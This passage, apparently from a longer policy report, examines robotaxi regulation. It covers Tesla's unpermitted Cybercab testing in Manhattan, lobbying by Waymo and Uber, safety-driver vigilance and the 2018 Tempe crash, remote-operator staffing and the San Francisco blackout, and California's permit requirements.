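Reyes and state Senator Luis Sepulveda, also from the Bronx, instead introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. It came around the time of Hochul's proposal, so it was a response to her plan, not to A11500. It has not passed either. The ban would have limited practical effect because driverless taxis are already illegal in New York. But legislators would have to repeal it before they could approve a pilot, which is a harder vote than amending a testing law.

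### Tesla's Cybercabs

In late August 2026 an editor at the news site Gothamist saw a Tesla Cybercab, a two-door car without side mirrors, at the entrance to the Brooklyn-Battery Tunnel. A reporter saw another on Fulton Street in Lower Manhattan in early September. Both had Texas license plates, and the driver on Fulton Street would not answer questions. It was unclear how many cars Tesla was testing or for how long. Tesla did not answer Khalifeh's requests for comment, and the management of its Brooklyn showroom said that the company does not respond to the press.

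In early September, Tesla began offering rides outside New York in Cybercabs without steering wheels, marketing them as a "fully autonomous fleet." The next day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an audit to check whether the cars met federal rules, according to ABC7 New York's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The agency sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla had answered them by November, but the public version of its reply contained no information, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026).

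The New York cars have steering wheels, so part of the federal question does not apply to them. But they lack side mirrors, and federal standards have long required one on the driver's side. Tesla never had to certify to the city that its cars meet those standards because it never applied for a permit.

Whether it should have applied depends on how one reads the city's rule. Some of the wording fits the city's view that the rule doesn't cover Level 2 systems. The rule describes the safety driver as someone who takes control when the technology fails, which is the job of a backup, not a Level 2 driver.

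But the rule's "part or all" definition supports the broader reading, and so does another clause. That clause requires permit holders to give the city whatever they report to federal regulators under an order on crashes, and the order explicitly covers Level 2 systems.

The wording better supports the broader reading. Even so, the city probably could not demand a permit, because only companies with state approval need one. The same gap would exempt a company that tested a Level 4 car without going through the state's approval process. The state could stop that company for breaking state law, but the city would have to rely on the state to do it.

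The decision therefore rests mainly with the state, and it may depend on whether Tesla's drivers keep a hand on the wheel. If they do, they may not need the exemption that a testing permit gives.

Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told Khalifeh that Tesla was creating an illusion of an automated driving system for the stock market and that "the technology is not there yet." If Wansley is right, the city has classified the cars correctly. The result is still awkward, because Tesla can call the Cybercab fully autonomous when it sells rides in Texas and supervised when it tests in Manhattan.

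Tesla's job listings suggest it plans to stay. In September it was hiring "AI safety operators" and data collection supervisors in Flushing, Queens, and in Buffalo, at $25 to $30 an hour. Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who studied Uber's growth in the city, thought Tesla might be trying to build a following before regulators could act, though he called this speculation. Uber entered the market by registering its cars under the existing black car rules, then in 2015 rallied its riders against a proposed cap. The City Council never passed that cap, and the number of Ubers grew to more than 80,000.

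The comparison has a limit, because Uber was already selling rides when it did this and Tesla can't sell any in New York.

### Lobbying

Waymo had spent more than $3 million lobbying city and state leaders by September 2025, according to THE CITY. It spent another $1.1 million at the state level in the first half of 2026, ranking ninth among all lobbying clients, according to preliminary state data reported by Jefferson (2026) in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*.

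Uber reported spending far more, $10.3 million over the same six months, but $9.1 million of that went to Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group it backs. The group reported spending $12.7 million, so the two spent about $13.8 million in total, not counting the overlap twice. Most of the money went into a campaign to change the state's car insurance law, and very little of it can have been related to robotaxis. The group's political committee spent a further $11.97 million supporting Hochul's re-election.

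Jefferson noted that each company's result matched its spending, with Uber getting most of the insurance changes it wanted and Waymo getting nothing. Two cases can't establish much, and the companies had different opponents. Waymo faced unions and drivers' groups, which can contribute money and also bring members to hearings and the polls.

Waymo's approach since then suggests it has drawn the same conclusion. In mid-September it helped launch A Better Road Forward, a nonprofit that plans community events, a website of testimonials and advertising. Waymo confirmed that it funds and advises the group, and said the group's leaders speak for themselves. The advisory board includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, and Mark Schroeder, who ran the state DMV for years while it was responsible for approving self-driving tests. Schroeder told Jefferson that part of the job would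 be talking to the unions, whose members staffed the DMV.

In July, Schwartz's team at Hunter College published a report critical of Waymo's safety record, then retracted and revised it after the company pointed out flaws in the analysis (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

California's freeway ban in November was a setback for Waymo and gives opponents of driverless taxis in New York a new example to cite. Bills that have not passed when the legislature's two-year term ends with 2026 will lapse, so supporters of A11500 and of the proposed New York ban will both have to introduce their bills again in January 2027.

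## What does a safety driver contribute?

New York judges a test car and its safety driver together, so the assessment depends heavily on how reliably the driver catches the system's mistakes. Much of the evidence on this comes from a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona and from studies of people supervising automated vehicles.

### The job, second by second

Suppose one of Eastline's test cars is heading down Broadway at 25 mph, the usual speed limit in the city, when a man steps off the curb without looking. The driver of an ordinary car would brake. A safety driver also has to judge whether the car has detected him, because the software may be about to brake by itself, a little later or harder than she would. She has to step in before the car hits him, but if she takes over whenever she feels uneasy, the engineers learn little about what the system can do.

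At 25 mph, a car covers about 37 feet every second. If a safety driver takes two seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide to act and press the brake, the car travels 73 feet, more than a quarter of a short Manhattan block. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 25 to 30 feet, for a total of about 100 feet. If a pedestrian steps out 60 feet ahead, even an alert safety driver can't stop in time, though she might steer around the pedestrian. A one-second glance at a screen adds another 37 feet to the stopping distance.

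A safety driver who reacts quickly does not always react well. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of alerts for Level 3 cars, notes that fast takeovers can come with abrupt braking, sideways movement and smaller safety margins. On a Manhattan avenue, a sudden swerve could put the car in a bike lane.

A safety driver is likely to be more useful when a mistake unfolds slowly than when someone steps into the road 60 feet ahead. When three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame in November 2026, a person at the wheel would probably have had several seconds to see the closure and steer away.

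### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's own automated driving system had been driving the car, a Volvo SUV, for 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and its cabin camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

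| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Traveling at about 45 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman 350 feet ahead but classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 243 feet away | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a crash is imminent but holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
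| 0.02 | Traveling at 39 mph, having slowed for a planned turn | Starts to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car going 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond, enough to prevent the crash. The safety driver failed to do so, although she was trained and had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

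Uber had also left the operator as almost the only protection. Its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time. Once it detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. It would not brake hard if that could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Uber had also set Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

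Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, it probably missed other violations. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

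The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

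In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers under SAE, published the guidance on safety drivers that New York's rule now names. AVSC (2019) recommends that candidates have at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the last three years. They should also pass a drug test and a background check, and interviewers should look for people who are interested in the technology but not naively confident in it.

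Training starts in the classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors make the system fail so that trainees can practice taking over. The guidance says companies should never cause these failures on public roads. New safety drivers then work under supervision in traffic. Early in testing, at least two people should be in the car.

The guidance suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline. It tells companies to cap working hours but doesn't specify a cap, pointing to federal limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 12 hours for train crews. It also bans personal phones, eating and headphones, and limits conversation to the safe operation of the car.

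SAE (2020) added this guidance to J3018, the other standard that New York names, and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of Argo AI, a self-driving developer, according to AVSC. Uber and Waymo joined AVSC in 2023.

The guidance gives companies a lot of freedom in how they monitor safety drivers, which was the weak point in Tempe. It calls for "some type of driver state monitoring", and a company whose system gives no live alerts can review recordings periodically instead. Uber had cameras and a policy of spot checks in 2018, so a company that relies on periodic reviews would improve on Uber's approach only by checking more often. A city that wants stricter monitoring would have to require live alerts or set a minimum number of reviews.

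The guidance covers only tests of Level 4 and Level 5 systems. The city regards Tesla's Cybercabs in New York as Level 2 cars, so the guidance does not apply to their drivers.

### How attention fades

The NTSB's review of the research concluded that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation, and that they detect failures less often when a system rarely fails. Suppose a test car makes a serious mistake every 10 miles. At an average of 8 mph in Manhattan traffic, the safety driver has to step in roughly every 75 minutes and has good reason to stay alert. If the car improves to one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, a driver supervising it six hours a day would wait about 42 working weeks for the next one.

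Most experiments on this use volunteers in simulators, so studies of working operators are valuable. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight safety operators of a small shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden, whose vehicles average about 8 mph. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The researchers decided beforehand where a careful operator needed to look at six places on the route, such as bus stops and junctions. The operators failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38% and to the rear in 58%.

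Operators' sleepiness started low but rose by about one point on a nine-point scale over each hour of driving. They were not significantly sleepier in the last hour of the shift than in the first, though their blinks were slightly longer, another sign of fatigue. This suggests that breaks help, and it may be a reason to take them more often than every two hours.

Some of the missed glances may be normal, because the researchers did not record the same people driving an ordinary bus. An operator can also notice a cyclist out of the corner of an eye, which the glasses do not record. But the employer had picked these operators for their good health and dedication and gave them sustainable schedules, so Ahlström and colleagues call the results a best case. In a second study over two months, only about 1% of shifts involved high sleepiness ratings, so fatigue does not explain most of the missed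 glances. The researchers suspect that the operators trusted the shuttle too much, could not sustain attention for long periods, or both.

They also heard of other occasions when shuttles ran red lights and hit obstacles. Those incidents show that the vehicles still needed a person on board, and that the person did not always step in.

An automation failure may lower a driver's trust only temporarily. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested volunteers on three drives in a simulated Level 3 car and found that they watched the system more when the drive was riskier. When the automation failed on the third drive, their trust dropped at once but later recovered completely. Level 3 drivers are allowed to do other things while the car drives, so a paid safety driver should do better, but trust could recover in much the same way.

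Some researchers doubt how well laboratory results apply to real work. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in attention is largely a product of how experimenters design their tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of this research, treats the objection as serious but reports that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time in realistic conditions. The Swedish results are consistent with this, since the operators were working their normal route.

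### Arguments over the requirement

Supporters of a mandatory safety driver mainly want someone to catch a system's mistakes while there is little evidence about how it performs in a particular city. Drivers' fading attention weakens this argument less than it might seem. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the safety driver catches nine out of ten, leaving one uncaught mistake every 100,000 miles. If the system improves to make a tenth as many mistakes and the driver, now bored, catches only half, one mistake goes uncaught every 200,000 miles, which is half the rate without a driver.

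Opponents can reply that this assumes the company builds the car as if nobody were there to help. Uber did the opposite when it held back emergency braking and relied on the operator. A safety driver can also cause a crash by taking over badly. A regulator can address the first problem fairly simply by requiring the car's own emergency braking to stay on during tests.

A second argument for safety drivers is that passengers may need help. The Swedish operators look after riders as well as the vehicle, and remote staff on a voice link can't lift someone who has collapsed. But under the AVSC guidance, safety drivers should not chat with passengers, and an attendant who only helps riders doesn't need to sit behind the wheel. California relies on remote staff and a passenger safety plan instead. In August 2026, the CPUC approved a filing that included Waymo's updated plan, which the company needed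 before it could extend its driverless service to more of the state and add a new vehicle, the Ojai.

The requirement is also supposed to protect jobs, and its cost is the main objection to it. At the $25 to $30 an hour that Tesla has offered operators in New York, keeping one person in a car for 16 hours a day costs $400 to $480 in wages. Waymo's California ride count and the fleet estimates for the state suggest that a robotaxi gives roughly 24 rides a day, so a safety driver would add about $17 to $20 to the cost of each ride. Few companies would run a large service at that cost. The requirement therefore protects existing taxi and app drivers by keeping robotaxis out, and it creates very few jobs for safety drivers. Its supporters may be content with that, but protecting drivers' jobs is a separate justification from safety.

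Requiring a safety driver also excludes some vehicles regardless of their safety record. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so a safety driver could not steer it. Federal regulators will let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years, and they have also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, according to Funk.

The most important objection for regulators is that supervised tests provide little evidence of how a car would perform alone. Waymo's clean record in New York has the same limitation. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done, but the estimate is only as good as the simulation. Raw takeover counts are also hard to interpret because people use "disengagement" for anything from a near miss to the end of a planned test, and the AVSC guidance avoids the term for that reason. Supporters of the requirement can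 fairly answer that these problems justify removing the driver in stages, after better evidence is available, rather than skipping supervised tests.

### Deciding that the person can leave

Companies and regulators have no agreed test for when to remove the safety driver. Waymo began testing in 2009 and made its first public-road trip without a driver in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The company combines simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how it also deliberately tests the software on the most dangerous situations, because they are rare in normal traffic. Waymo used this method, one of many, before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. It also considers operational matters, such as managing its test drivers' fatigue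 and planning with emergency services, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

Nuro, a self-driving company working with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, followed a similar path more quickly. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro began testing Lucid cars around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, with an operator in every car. It also used large-scale simulation and ran the cars empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way. California gave Nuro a driverless testing permit in May 2026, but the company did not announce driverless tests on public roads until November. The companies plan to offer rides to Uber employees next and to the public in early 2027.

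California's regulators also look at some of this evidence. Their first rules for cars with nobody inside took effect on 2 April 2018, about two weeks after the Tempe crash, according to a hearing paper from the California Assembly (2026). The DMV has the required test miles, the safety case and data on takeovers by safety drivers, most recently for a year in which companies drove more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). Most of this evidence comes from the companies, so the regulators' decisions depend heavily on the companies' honesty and on whether the regulators can check their work.

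Regulators can also require a safety driver again after allowing a company to operate without one. Since November 2026, California has let Waymo test on the state's freeways only with a specialist at the wheel. The restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo said the incidents near a Route 101 construction site caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier fixes.

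## What do remote operators do, and which rules cover them?

Once a robotaxi has no safety driver, only remote operators can help with its driving, sometimes from another continent. The rules that cover them depend mostly on whether they give the car guidance or drive it themselves.

### Advice and control

Remote assistants give a stuck vehicle information or suggestions while its own system keeps driving. Remote drivers steer and brake the vehicle themselves over a data link. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state finalized in April 2026, makes the same distinction. Under those rules, a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car advice or a new goal so it can continue its trip.

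In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck acts on their suggestions only if it can do so safely. Most of the others gave similar answers.

Motional's letter describes a typical call, in which a robotaxi reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, such as cones across its lane. When the software can't determine how to proceed, it stops the car and sends a request to a center in Las Vegas, with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent looks through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another path, perhaps two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The software checks the car's surroundings again before moving, and the car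 stays where it is if someone is standing in the suggested path. If the agent can't resolve the problem, Motional may send a person to the car.

Waymo's cars don't always stop when they send a request to remote staff. According to Waymo's letter, the software sends a request whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently go ahead, and it resolves most requests itself before anyone replies. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a rider has left the car. Others are for a path around an obstacle. After a collision, a separate team in the United States talks to the police and the rider and arranges towing.

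Unlike a safety driver, a remote assistant doesn't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, but does have to make sense of each scene within seconds, without having seen what led up to it.

Two of the companies can also move a car more directly. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a stranded car need not wait for someone to fetch it. Waymo's agents have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo does not call this remote driving, although it comes close to California's definition.

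### Why delay limits remote driving

A remote driver always sees the road slightly late, and the driver's commands also reach the car late. The signal delay for Waymo's American centers is typically 150 milliseconds each way. With that delay, a remotely driven car would travel for an extra 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, on top of the driver's own reaction time. That would add 11 feet to the stopping distance at 25 mph and about 4 feet at Tesla's 10 mph limit.

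Delay also makes steering harder, because the remote driver corrects for a position the car has already left and can easily overcorrect. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A mobile connection can also slow down or drop without warning. If it drops, a car that relies on a remote driver has nobody driving it.

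Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving does, because the car's software keeps watching for obstacles while the car waits for advice. Waymo says the whole exchange takes a matter of seconds, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. The advice can still be out of date when it arrives, and the companies rely on the car's final check to catch that.

The car's check on a remote assistant's answer can fail. Markey's office points to an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Software that requests help because it can't interpret a scene is poorly equipped to check the answer. It can detect whether the road ahead is clear, but a clear road doesn't mean the car may legally go.

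### How many people, and where

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only usable staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Each agent covered fewer active cars than that, since some would have been charging or parked. Around half the agents work in the Philippines.

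The table combines the companies' letters with the figures they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay on the link, one way | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
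| Zoox | Several US centers | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility said the numbers are not comparable between companies. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop shows that its cars have improved at one task, but not how many requests remain.

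Waymo's staffing puts a loose upper limit on how often its cars can request help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or about 340 miles of driving an hour for each person on duty. If every answer took 30 seconds and staff never paused, they could handle about one request every three miles, though the real rate is probably far lower.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in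 requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed.

The Voice of San Francisco reported that data Waymo filed with the CPUC showed 1,593 stoppages during the outage. Each lasted two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). SFCTA probably mistook stops for cars when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since one car could stop several times and estimates put Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 1,200 cars nine months later.

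People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported from a city hearing that San Francisco dispatchers called the company's line for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that Waymo take its cars off the streets. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

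Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, clearing this kind of gridlock may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately.

Philip Koopman, who had pressed New York to adopt outside training standards for safety drivers, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

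The number of requests may not be the whole explanation. At 30 seconds each, answering requests for all 7,000 crossings and 1,593 long stops would have taken about 72 hours of work, or about an hour for 70 people. Perhaps most of the requests arrived together, took much longer than usual, or needed agents with a certification that few people on duty had. The phone network may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals, and adding staff doesn't help a car that has lost its connection to them.

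Waymo promised a software update to let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The update should reduce requests to remote operators in the next blackout. It is less clear how it would help in a new kind of event that the whole fleet could not handle alone. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

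California's requirement that companies answer emergency officials within 30 seconds took effect on 1 July 2026. It carries out a law passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and was not a response to the 53-minute hold. The state's new reports on immobilized vehicles would leave out most of what happened on the day of the hold, because they cover only cars that stop in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives them. That probably includes the 63 cars that people had to fetch, but not a car that blocked a lane for ten minutes while waiting for an answer and then drove on.

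### What the rules require

California regulates remote drivers much more strictly than remote assistants. A remote driver needs a personal permit from the DMV, three years with a valid license and a good driving record, including no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid license and the company's own training and certification for each type of request. These requirements apply to both driverless testing and commercial service. The DMV had planned to issue permits to assistants too, but dropped the plan after companies objected that assistants do not drive. The DMV added that permits would be a burden in a job with frequent turnover.

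Assistants must also be able to immobilize a car and help emergency officials move it. The company has to monitor the data link continuously over a redundant network and explain what the car does if the link fails. Its safety case must state the average and longest delays, but the state sets no maximum. The state also sets no minimum number of staff, and a company only has to describe how it decides how many people it needs. The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars.

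California limits taxi drivers to 12 hours of driving in a 24-hour period before a six-hour break, but sets no such limit for people who drive robotaxis remotely, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under seven hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes on the job.

Germany gives remote staff a legal role. Its Road Traffic Act, which legislators amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving system and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes, much like Motional's agents. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. A 2022 regulation requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Germany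 regulates remote driving separately and began allowing it on a trial basis in December 2025.

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued safety guidelines that let a robotaxi company replace the person on board with remote staff if the city government agrees. The guidelines require at least one remote worker for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

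New York sets no standard for remote staff because its testing rule requires a person in the driver's seat. If legislators removed that requirement, the state would need new rules on training, data links and staffing.

### Licenses, location and staffing levels

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and politicians in both parties have objected. On 16 February 2026, Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, published a letter urging the Department of Transportation to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Senator Edward J. Markey argues in his report that staff in the Philippines lack American licenses, work over a slower connection and may be subject to foreign law. He promised a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

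Waymo replies that these staff hold Philippine driver's licenses, have clean driving records, learn American road rules and retrain every six months. It says its American team handles the most complex emergencies. It also says that delay depends more on the path data takes through the network than on physical distance. Its two American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay.

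Delay is a weak argument against providing remote assistance from overseas, since an extra tenth of a second hardly matters in an exchange that takes several seconds. Foreign jurisdiction is a more serious concern, because American investigators may find it harder to question staff or obtain records abroad.

The school bus case somewhat supports the argument about licenses, since a remote assistant needs to know when traffic must stop for a bus. But Markey's report doesn't state whether the assistant in that case held an American license. California accepts foreign licenses. A strict license requirement would exclude a few of Motional's remote staff, who can't get a license because of a physical disability. A test on local traffic law would check more directly whether assistants know the rules.

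Minimum staffing is the most expensive demand. Requiring one remote worker for every three cars would add about $6 to the cost of a ride, a third of what a safety driver on the same pay would add. Requiring one for every 43 cars would add less than 50 cents. Supporters can argue that a ratio gives regulators a number to check and guarantees some spare capacity when unusually many cars need help. Waymo replies that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so a fixed ratio would soon force companies to pay idle workers.

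A regulator could instead limit how long a car may block a lane while it waits for an answer, and require a company to take cars off the road when its staff fall behind. These rules would deal with the harm San Francisco suffered and let each company decide how many staff to use. Zoox says it already makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

To set either kind of limit sensibly, a state would need data on how often cars ask for help and how long they wait. Waymo said it objected to giving those figures in a letter that might become public without legal protection, so a state could require them as a permit condition and keep them confidential.

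## How do other American states let taxis run with nobody at the wheel?

California, Arizona and Texas all let companies run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and they differ mainly in what a company must show first. California requires test miles, a written safety case and approval from two agencies. Arizona requires little more than a signed statement. Texas did not require companies to file anything until May 2026.

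### California's permits

Suppose Eastline, the hypothetical company with six test cars, wants to sell driverless rides in San Francisco instead of testing in Manhattan. It first needs a testing permit from the state DMV. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules adopted in April 2026, sets a two-year fee of $3,600 for up to 10 cars and 20 safety drivers. Eastline must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, the same sum as in New York. Before driving on public roads, it must test the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the streets, hours and weather it plans to drive in. It may give the public free rides during the tests.

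To remove the safety driver, Eastline needs a second permit, which costs another $3,600. It must first drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver aboard, covering all the operating conditions in its application. It must then report the past year's system failures, crashes and hard braking, and certify that the cars are Level 4 or 5. Eastline must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but it does not need their consent.

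The third permit is for deployment, which includes any service that charges a fare. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Eastline must drive another 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty and pay $3,275. A company with a Level 3 car, which needs a driver to take over on request, can skip the driverless phase and apply after the first 50,000 miles. Unlike New York City's one-year permit, a deployment permit has no end date.

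The three fees total $10,475, about what New York City charges for two years of testing with a safety driver. The engineering and the driving cost much more.

Before it approves a deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the driving system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of a crash, death or injury, or of making an injury worse. The last part is probably a response to the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The earlier rules required the vehicles to be "safe to operate on public roads". As Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, the new rules do not define "unreasonable", so a company cannot know in advance how good its system has to be.

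New York's standard, "more safely than a human driver," names a comparison, but the listed reasons for refusing a permit there don't include an unconvincing claim to meet it. California's DMV can refuse a company whose evidence does not persuade it, and can have outside experts read the safety case. California's standard is vaguer, but it probably does more for safety because officials can enforce it.

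To carry passengers, Eastline also needs a charter carrier's license from the CPUC, the kind limousine companies hold, and then the commission's permits for driverless service.

### What the test miles can show

The mileage thresholds are new in the 2026 rules, and they are harder for smaller companies to meet. If each of Eastline's six cars drove 100 miles a day, each 50,000-mile phase would take about 12 weeks. Waymo's whole fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in February 2026, and at that rate it would cover 50,000 miles in roughly two hours.

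Waymo tests well beyond the minimum. Euan Guttridge, who runs technical programs at the company, described testing a new city over "many hundreds of thousands of miles" before opening it to selected riders, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). The thresholds are therefore likely to matter most for companies that are new, short of money or in a hurry, and it makes sense to slow those companies down.

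California counts an ordinary car's test miles only if the company drives them under a state permit and in the intended operating conditions, so miles in Phoenix do not count. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, but companies may drive up to 400,000 of those in other states. California has in effect sided with Sam Schwartz, the former New York traffic commissioner who doubted that Waymo's experience in other cities would carry over to Manhattan. The few thousand miles that Waymo drove in New York would have fallen far short of California's first threshold.

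A company that wants to add a new area, type of road or car model, raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or change its days or hours of service has to drive 25,000 more test miles. This makes sense for a company that runs only at night and wants to start running at noon, when the streets have far more pedestrians and delivery trucks. Read literally, the rule also applies to a company that only wants to add Sundays.

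### How long Waymo took

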